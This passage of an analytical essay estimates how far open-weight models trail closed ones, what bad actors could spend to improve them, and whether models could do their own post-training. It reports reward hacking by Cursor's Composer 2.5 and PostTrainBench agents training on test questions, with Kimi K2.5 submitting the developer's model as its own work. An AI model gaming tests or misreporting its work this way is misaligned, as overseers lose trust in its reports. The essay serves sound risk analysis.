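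The cybersecurity training achieved very little. On professional-level competition puzzles, the retrained model's score was within the margin of error of the original's, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the tests. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that removing refusals and using a browser, which had helped most in biology, were useless here. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after the training, the model made no attempt to use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

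Most of the failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent and had little to do with hacking. It gave up on promising approaches, wasted time on slow commands, and guessed when it should have kept working. gpt-oss had already had a lot of training meant to fix these weaknesses. Anyone trying to build AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, which requires a highly autonomous system, would have to fix them.

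The team also tried letting the model choose among several possible next steps, and none of their additional methods gained more than four points. Allowing many more attempts would help, at least on paper. To estimate how much, they extended the usual formula for pass@k to

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*).

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. If *α* is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts, and a smaller *α* means each retry adds less. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional puzzles after 367 attempts.

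OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either subject, and the company released gpt-oss. Three outside reviewers had checked the method: SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

### How much the study settles

The study is careful and unusually open about its weaknesses, but it was designed to inform one release decision. It covers only two subjects, one model and one budget, so it doesn't show what a state could achieve by spending ten times as much.

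It's hard to tell whether OpenAI overestimated or underestimated what a real attacker could do. Its staff had better training software than almost anyone outside the leading laboratories, and some of their data required experts to assemble. But Wallace and colleagues call their training sets small and their scaffolds basic, and they didn't resume pretraining. One piece of evidence suggests that more pretraining on biology wouldn't have been an easy way to improve the model. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model without that reduction.

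The result also depends on the choice of model. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, so Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements but no dramatic change in general ability. A model fresh from pretraining would have more room to improve. The result is therefore good evidence that spending a few million dollars on a well-trained model adds little to its cybersecurity ability, but much weaker evidence about open models in general.

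If each release is judged only by what it adds to the models already available, a series of small improvements can reach a dangerous level even though every release looks harmless. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk too. Their comparison is also uneven because they retrained only gpt-oss. The other open models in the table might have gained just as much from the same treatment.

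### Tests on the open models of 2026

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating worst-case tests like this as a necessary step before an open release. No developer of a leading 2026 open model seems to have published a test as thorough as OpenAI's. Governments have tested several of these models, but mostly without modifying them.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without making a special effort to draw out their best performance. AISI says its results probably understate the models' maximum ability slightly. The gap may indeed be small, given how little OpenAI gained from cybersecurity training, but nobody has checked this on these models.

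In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results and mentions no further training:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
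| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is the source for the American models' average on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't interfere with either test, so removing them would have done little to improve its results.

A year earlier, gpt-oss had scored zero on all five of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, even after OpenAI's best efforts to improve it. The networks were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, it looks as though a bad actor would have gained more in cybersecurity by waiting a year and downloading a newer model than by spending that year and a few million dollars improving gpt-oss.

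### Companies that build on other people's models

Unlike the attacker OpenAI imagined, honest companies can work in the open and spend as much as their customers will pay for. Prime Intellect, an American company that makes tools for training models, published one of the most detailed accounts of building on an open model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started with the pretrained version of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model from Z.ai, and did all the post-training itself.

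The work occupied 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips for two months, including trial runs. That is at most about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.8 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, which is in the same range as the budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker. Each step of reinforcement learning gave the model 256 problems and 16 attempts at each. A step took 480 chips about 25 minutes, or around $500 at the same price.

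Z.ai, the original developer, had post-trained the same model, which allows an unusually clean comparison with an outsider's results. Scores are in per cent.

| Test | Z.ai's version | INTELLECT-3 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 84.6 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 | 73.4 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 71.6 |
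| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 73.9 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 84.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 73.3 | 74.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 17.9 |

Prime Intellect's version beat Z.ai's on every test. An outsider without the original data or training code can therefore do better post-training than the company that made the model, at least for a mid-sized model in 2025. Prime Intellect's version led by 6 to 8 points on the first four tests but by only about 1 point on the two hardest, which require a lot of specialised knowledge. Senghaas and colleagues didn't include the leading closed models, but the open model DeepSeek V3.2 beat Prime Intellect's on four of the six tests. They believe further training would have helped, because the scores were still rising when they stopped.

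They also published the training software, the full recipe and most of what someone would need to repeat the work. They wanted to help independent researchers and small companies catch up with the big laboratories, but the same material presumably helps bad actors too.

Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, went further with a much larger model. It built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first resumed pretraining on mostly code data, then applied reinforcement learning to realistic programming jobs inside a copy of its own product.

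Resuming pretraining can raise the limit that pretraining places on later training. Cursor tested this by giving three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting code, the higher it scored after reinforcement learning. Cursor also found that Composer 2's best result over several attempts improved along with its average, so the training probably did more than make existing abilities more reliable.

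These are the scores from Cursor's own scaffold, in per cent, beside GPT-5.4, the strongest closed model in its comparison:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 91% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 75% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 74% |

Composer 2, in the first row, also beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2% on CursorBench. But Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work, and it trained Composer on tasks designed to resemble what its users do.

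Composer 2's gains on the public tests look smaller after accounting for the scaffold. Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own set-up, which would reduce Composer 2's gain from 8.6 points to 0.7. Cursor describes the two models as similar on this test. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 closed 45% of the gap between Moonshot's and OpenAI's models, using the scores each company reported for its own model. That is still a large improvement for a company that hadn't pretrained the model.

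Cursor's training took a lot of engineering. The company ran hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at a time for the model to practise on, and wrote its own low-level code for the chips. One common shortcut in how the chips do division made the training collapse after about a hundred steps. Someone with a downloaded model and a rented cluster would have to discover many problems like this, or hire people who already knew about them.

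For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the same base model and used 25 times as many artificial training tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model became good at cheating on them. In one task, it had to rebuild a deleted feature and found a leftover file it could use to recover part of the answer. A model that earns its rewards by cheating isn't learning the skill, so Cursor needed monitoring software to catch this.

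The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 matched those two closed models on tests such as CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual, at a much lower price. This is broadly consistent with independent testing by the firm Artificial Analysis, which ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

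Cursor used 85% of the computing budget for its own additional training. If the other 15% is what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, Cursor added nearly six times the computation of the original training. Typical fine-tuning adds less than 1%. So the clearest case of a modified open model matching closed ones, in a single field, came from a company that seems to have done most of the training itself.

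### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is cheaper because someone else has already paid to develop the teacher model's abilities. When the teacher is a closed model, the person modifying the open model collects its answers through the ordinary paid service. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration may be preparing to act against this practice as intellectual property theft.

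A student can do better than its teacher in some ways. Suppose the teacher succeeds on 40% of its attempts at a certain kind of problem, and a program can check the answers. If the modifier trains the student only on the correct answers, the student may be right more than 40% of the time. A student could also learn from several teachers with different strengths. But if no teacher ever solves a problem, the student has no correct answers to learn from.

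Senghaas and colleagues fine-tuned INTELLECT-3 on more than 200 billion tokens of examples, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1, before training it with reinforcement learning. The finished model beat R1 on four of the six tests, though R1 is more than six times its size. R1 scored higher on the two hardest tests, where knowledge matters most.

I would be careful about crediting distillation with this, because Z.ai's version of the same model also beat R1 on both mathematics tests. Much of the strength was probably already in the pretrained model, and Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning after the distillation would have added more. The example shows that starting with a weaker teacher doesn't permanently limit a model, but not that imitation alone carried this one past R1.

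Training an open model on a stronger model's solutions doesn't always improve it. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on solutions to hacking puzzles from a forerunner of o3. It didn't improve, even when it rephrased the solutions before training.

Cursor found a way to use distillation without a stronger model. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake in training, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, software inserted a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools. The model with the hint served as the teacher, and Cursor trained the model to give the same probabilities when it didn't have the hint. This can take a model beyond any existing teacher, but somebody has to know the right hint. That is easy when the mistake is calling a missing tool, but nobody knows what hint would make a model learn a new job as well as a person does.

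Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may also leave gaps in the new model's abilities. The Decoder suggests this might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at cybersecurity. The closed models' safeguards may have blocked the most dangerous answers, leaving Kimi K3 unable to learn from them. This is only a guess, and Moonshot may have concentrated on other things.

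### Large gains in one field, small ones elsewhere

The biggest improvements came in areas such as programming, where a company had realistic tasks, a reliable way to check the results, and a great deal of computing power. The gains shrank as the tests moved further from the tasks used in training, from 25 points on CursorBench to about 1 point for INTELLECT-3 on the hardest science questions. The INTELLECT-3 figure compares two post-trained versions of the same model, so it shows what a second, well-funded attempt added to the first and understates the full effect of post-training.

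None of this would be AGI under most definitions. Composer's improvement would barely count under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out specialised professional skills. It would count for more under OpenAI's charter, but programming is a small part of all paid work. A modifier would have to repeat Cursor's success in many other occupations, most of which lack automatic tests that show whether the job is done.

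No modified open model seems to have led the frontier in general ability. But hardly anyone has tried to build one that would, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Cursor wanted a good, cheap programming model, Prime Intellect wanted to show off its tools, and OpenAI was looking for two specific dangers. Someone trying to make an open model better at everything might get further than these examples suggest, although they would have to spread their money over far more kinds of training. The typical attempt probably achieved less than these did, because companies tend to publish their successes.

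Cursor has now stopped building on open models. In spring 2026 it said that a shortage of computing power had held back its training, and it began working with SpaceX, which later bought the company. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, Cursor is training its next model from scratch with ten to twenty times the computation of its earlier ones, and intends it for more than programming. This doesn't prove that Kimi K2.5 couldn't be improved further, because access to one of the world's largest data centres would tempt any company to start again. But Cursor knew better than almost anyone how far an open model could go, and it chose to do its own pretraining once it wanted a more general model and had the computing power.

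## How far behind are open models, and what would closing the gap cost?

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are roughly three to eight months behind the best closed models that the public can use, depending on who measures the gap and how. A bad actor who wants something better than today's open models can pay to improve one or wait a few months for a company to publish a better one for free.

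### Turning test scores into months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, estimates the gap using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI has its own index of general ability, and Barry used a cybersecurity version of it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The American government's CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. Britain's AISI tested both models on cybersecurity.

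| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| Mozilla | Trend across models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

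Raschka's method is the simplest. He takes an open model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

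Epoch AI evens out these ups and downs by averaging the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. It redrew its benchmark results at random many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. This rule is generous to open models. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the average gap from four months to six.

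Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements of task length and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74).

CAISI borrows a method from school testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, chosen so that the chance of success,

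*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)),

fits the observed results as closely as possible. CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of about 14 to 1 in the odds. On a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

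### Why the estimates differ

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and hasn't published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't choose them for their results.

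Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests. A plausible reason is that their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. When people separated the two kinds of test in 2026, they found a gap of about 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Private tests are probably the better guide for questions about AGI, since most definitions of it require ability on unfamiliar tasks. But they can exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups sometimes make the models perform slightly worse. To rule this out, CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score.

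The measured gap also depends on the age of the test. SemiAnalysis points out that developers improve on each benchmark until it is no longer hard enough to separate models, so a single fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading history. On old tests, all models score near the top and the gap nearly disappears.

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short exercises, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. If the difference is real, open models are further behind at working alone for a long time, which OpenAI's definition of AGI requires, than they are at short tasks.

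None of these measurements includes unreleased models, as both Raschka and Epoch AI mention. OpenAI has described an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, which produced its Navier–Stokes proof. If a laboratory has a model for three months before releasing it, K3.1 Pro is about six months behind the real frontier instead of three.

### Is the gap closing?

In June, the company Doubleword fitted a line to the gap on one popular index and extended it to zero, which gave the date in the title of its *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). Doubleword also averaged the gap over 18 tests and found that it had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model three months behind.

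Other trends are mixed. AISI's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, though it warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from three months to four. The length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, by Mozilla's figures. If nothing changed, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Doubleword's prediction is a good reason not to rely on that.

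The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays constant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a three-month lag now represents as much progress as a six-month lag did then.

Even so, waiting is attractive for a bad actor. OpenAI's president believes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is AGI. If that is right and open models stay three to eight months behind, one will reach Astra's level between December 2026 and May 2027, without the bad actor paying for any training.

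### The cost of the arithmetic

Training a language model takes roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six.

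Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters is pretrained on 30 trillion tokens and later fine-tuned on 300 million. Suppose also that a data-centre chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^19 |
| Chip-hours | 6.25 million | 63 |
| Cost | $12.5 million | $125 |

Fine-tuning costs a hundred-thousandth as much as the $12.5 million training run because it uses a hundred-thousandth as many tokens. Anyone who downloads the model gets the result of that run for free.

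These numbers are realistic for the final run. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Mistral used 4,000 chips for two months, or about 5.8 million chip-hours, although its chips were newer and faster than the one in the example. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour.

DeepSeek added that this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments, and the calculation above leaves out the same things. Developers have to pay for training runs that fail. Engineers who can run a large cluster are highly paid. Data can cost more than the computing, especially if experts have to write or check it. Someone modifying an open model faces all of these costs on a smaller scale, so a $125 run may need weeks of preparation and dozens of attempts.

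Reinforcement learning would cost much more. Suppose the hypothetical model makes a million attempts at various tasks and writes 20,000 tokens in each. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six, so the total is 8 × 10^21 operations. That would cost about $11,000, nearly 90 times as much as the fine-tuning run. The real cost would probably be several times higher, because chips work inefficiently when a model writes one token at a time. Running the tasks costs extra, especially if each attempt needs its own simulated computer. Prime Intellect's two months of post-training cost as much as $1.8 million, for a model with far fewer parameters than the leading ones.

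### Fitting the model into memory

Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per weight, so it needs eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them would cost $36 an hour, or about $26,000 a month. That is the minimum for loading the model, before processing any text or doing any training.

Training every weight takes far more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the direction in which to adjust it, and 12 for a more precise copy and a record of recent adjustments. For K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters, that comes to 45 terabytes, which takes 560 chips to hold. The arithmetic is a much smaller obstacle, because only 104 billion parameters are active for each token. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes about 130 chip-hours of arithmetic, which would cost $260, and the 560 chips could in theory finish in a quarter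 of an hour. The difficulty is getting hundreds of well-connected chips at the same time, and software that can split one model across them.

Someone modifying a model can avoid most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction, which takes only slightly more memory than running the model. They can also choose a smaller model, such as GLM-5.3, whose 753 billion parameters fit on five chips at four bits per weight.

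### What each kind of actor could afford

With the same prices, an assumed budget for each actor gives a rough idea of what they could do.

| Actor | Assumed computing budget | Operations | Compared with pretraining the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $20,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.16% of one run |
| Criminal or terrorist group | $5 million | 3.6 × 10^24 | 40% of one run |
| Company | $200 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 16 runs |
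| State | $2 billion | 1.4 × 10^27 | 160 runs |

An individual could pay for 160 of the small fine-tuning runs, but not for anything resembling pretraining. Hosted fine-tuning services remove much of the memory problem. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a small correction on a model it already has loaded and shares among many customers. But the company can inspect the examples and close the account, so a bad actor using such a service gives up the privacy that makes open weights attractive. Someone can work on smaller models at home in complete privacy. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

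Individuals can also afford to run a model for a long time, which is useful for testing scaffolds. AISI calculated that 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

For a criminal group, money may be less of an obstacle than secrecy. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the US Senate in 2024 that the company had paid hackers a ransom of $22 million, which is more than the invented model's final pretraining run would cost. Criminals also steal computing time, usually by breaking into someone's cloud account and running software at the owner's expense. If a group used 64 chips for two weeks before the owner noticed, it would gain about 21,500 chip-hours, worth $43,000, which is plenty for fine-tuning. Pretraining the invented model would take about 290 such thefts, and chips scattered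 across many accounts would work poorly because chips have to exchange data constantly during training. A group like this would therefore benefit a good deal from downloading a free model that has already been pretrained.

A reckless company can hire staff and rent computing power openly, so its main limit is money. If Cursor really added nearly six times the computation that went into Kimi K2.5, Epoch AI's estimate for that model implies that the addition took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $46 million at these prices. Many technology companies could raise that much, though few investors would pay for it without expecting a product.

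A state could pay for every stage itself, including the failed runs. But it may be unable to buy the best chips, because the United States restricts their export, and a poor or isolated state may have few people who can use them. An open model saves such a state the cost of pretraining and perhaps a year or two of learning how to do it. A state with a strong laboratory mainly benefits from seeing how a competitor built its model.

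### Is the barrier falling?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put results from many benchmarks on a single scale so they could compare models that had not been given the same tests. They estimated that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability to about a sixth of the previous year's amount.

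Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports something similar in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. At the prices above, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, which the company in the table could afford.

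Epoch AI's estimates show that compute and ability are now only loosely related. The costs in the last column assume the same price for every model, so they aren't what the developers paid.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's ability score | Cost at the prices above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | $29 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | $690 million |
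| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | $92 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | $8 million |

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 less than six months later, apparently with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute. That would mean the compute needed fell even faster than sixfold a year, but the comparison probably overstates Moonshot's efficiency. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If the estimate for GPT-5 is also too high, the real difference in compute is smaller.

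Copying may also explain some of it. A report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. The committee has a reason to emphasise this copying because it wants Congress to act against it, but the claim is plausible because distillation is common.

If the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling sixfold a year, a level that costs $139 million today would cost $23 million in a year, $3.9 million in two years and $640,000 in three. The criminal group in the table could afford it in just under two years, and the individual in about five. The falling cost matters most if AGI is defined by a fixed standard, such as the well-educated adult in the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. It helps less if a bad actor wants to match the frontier, because the frontier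 laboratories use the same savings to build more capable models.

Cheaper pretraining also weakens the argument that open weights are decisive. If a group can train a model of the required ability from scratch for $4 million, it doesn't need to download one. For now, downloading a model saves more money than most small groups have.

The efficiency estimates describe what the best developers achieve, which outsiders may not match. Leading laboratories guard their methods closely. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who downloads a very efficient model can use it but may not know how to make the next one as efficient.

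Testing which ideas work also takes computing power. If a team tests 100 ideas, each with a run 1% as large as the final one, the tests together use as much computing power as the final run. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so the team also needs a few bigger trials. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress.

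Secrecy seems to delay strong competitors by months, not years. Moonshot and Z.ai have matched earlier closed models with less hardware than the leading American companies, and they publish technical reports that help others do the same. But both companies have skilled researchers and large computing clusters. The four actors don't benefit equally from these reports. A company can use them to train a better model, while an individual mostly has to wait for the next model to be released.

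## Could an open model be used to build its own successor?

Cursor and Prime Intellect employed engineers who knew what to train and how. But if a downloaded model can do AI research, its owner doesn't need to know how to reach AGI. They can have the model work on improving a copy of itself, have the improved copy work on the next version, and continue for as long as they can pay for the chips. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

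How far someone could get by using an open model to build its successor depends on whether each round of improvement helps the next. Suppose again that AGI, under whichever definition is in use, is set at 100 points, and that an open model starts at 96 and gains 2 points in the first round. If every round adds half as much as the one before, the model reaches 98, then 99, then 99.5, but never 100. If every round adds 2 points, it reaches 100 in two rounds. A better model should find improvements faster, but the easy improvements run out first, and nobody knows which effect would be larger for someone working alone with an open model.

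### One round of research

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can do post-training, includes a good example of a single round. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to make Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model fresh from pretraining, better at writing short Python functions.

The agent first tested the model, which got 0 out of 20. It then searched the web for a suitable dataset and wrote a training program, with a filter to remove anything that resembled the test questions. Its first run used about 203,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, and the trained model scored 28.7%. Another run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The model fees came to $4.62.

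Choosing what to try took judgement, and a bad first choice used more than half the time. The training examples came from a public dataset, but no such dataset would exist for a skill that current models lack. Training required the chip. Evaluation was the easy part, because a program can run a Python function and check the answer.

Many of the abilities that AGI requires have no such check, and even automatic tests can mislead. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. A loop that keeps whatever scores best would also keep the changes that maintainers would reject.

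With larger models, the cost of the experiments matters more. The hypothetical reinforcement learning run of a million attempts cost about $11,000. If one idea in twenty works and each needs a run like that to test, an improvement costs $220,000 on average. An individual with $20,000 could test one idea, while a criminal group with $5 million could expect to find about 23 improvements. If the model were better at choosing ideas and one in five worked, the cost would fall to $55,000. Even if every idea worked, each improvement would still cost $11,000.

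### Agents against the developers' own post-training

The full benchmark pairs four small open models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven tests. The agents get no starter code or data. They may use any training method, but they may not train on the test questions or swap in a different model. The table shows the first results, from March 2026, as percentages averaged over the four models. The second column shows the untrained models' scores when the prompt included a few worked examples.

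| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | Developers' own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Advanced science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
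| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| **Weighted average** | **7.5** | **18.1** | **23.2** | **51.1** |

In ten hours on one chip, Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions. On four of the seven tests, though, putting a few examples in the prompt (second column) worked slightly better than the agent's training. Nearly all of the agent's lead over prompting came from function calling, where a model has to write a correctly formatted command for another program. Untrained models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% just by fixing that. Getting to 50% would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or a new method. Every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning, and only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning.

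Agents did beat the developers on a few narrow targets. One agent trained SmolLM3, a model from Hugging Face, to score 91% on function calling, compared with 84% for the official version. But the agent trained it for that test alone, whereas Hugging Face wanted a general assistant. Under most definitions of AGI, a general assistant is the harder and more relevant goal.

Open-weight models were worse at doing the research. GLM-5 scored 13.9% and Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3%, while GLM-4.7 left the average unchanged at 7.5%. The scaffold may explain some of this. The open models ran in a general-purpose scaffold in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored only 7.7%, compared with 19.7% in OpenAI's own. But the general-purpose scaffold made little difference to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored about 17% either way. A bad actor could also rent a closed agent to improve an open model, as in most of these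 experiments, although the closed model's developer could notice and cut them off.

These scores are already old. The best Claude result rose from 9.9% to 23.2% within about six months, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. Scaffolds have also improved. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores on PostTrainBench by giving the agent more structure. One organises its attempts at collecting data into a tree and records what worked, and another splits the job into planning, data, training and evaluation stages. RSI-Dojo itself produces large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can record agents working on them and train a model on the recordings. If that works well, the model itself learns the skill, and anyone with an open model and enough chips could train theirs the same way.

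Agents also broke the rules. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs, mostly for training on test questions or close copies of them. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect violations and gave those runs the untrained model's score. Someone who relies on an AI because they can't do the research themselves would have trouble noticing fake improvements like these.

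Running all 28 combinations cost at most $840 in chip time, plus about $170 in fees with GLM-5 as the agent, so cost is not an obstacle at this scale. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has 700 times as many parameters as the largest model in the benchmark, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

### Research without an answer key

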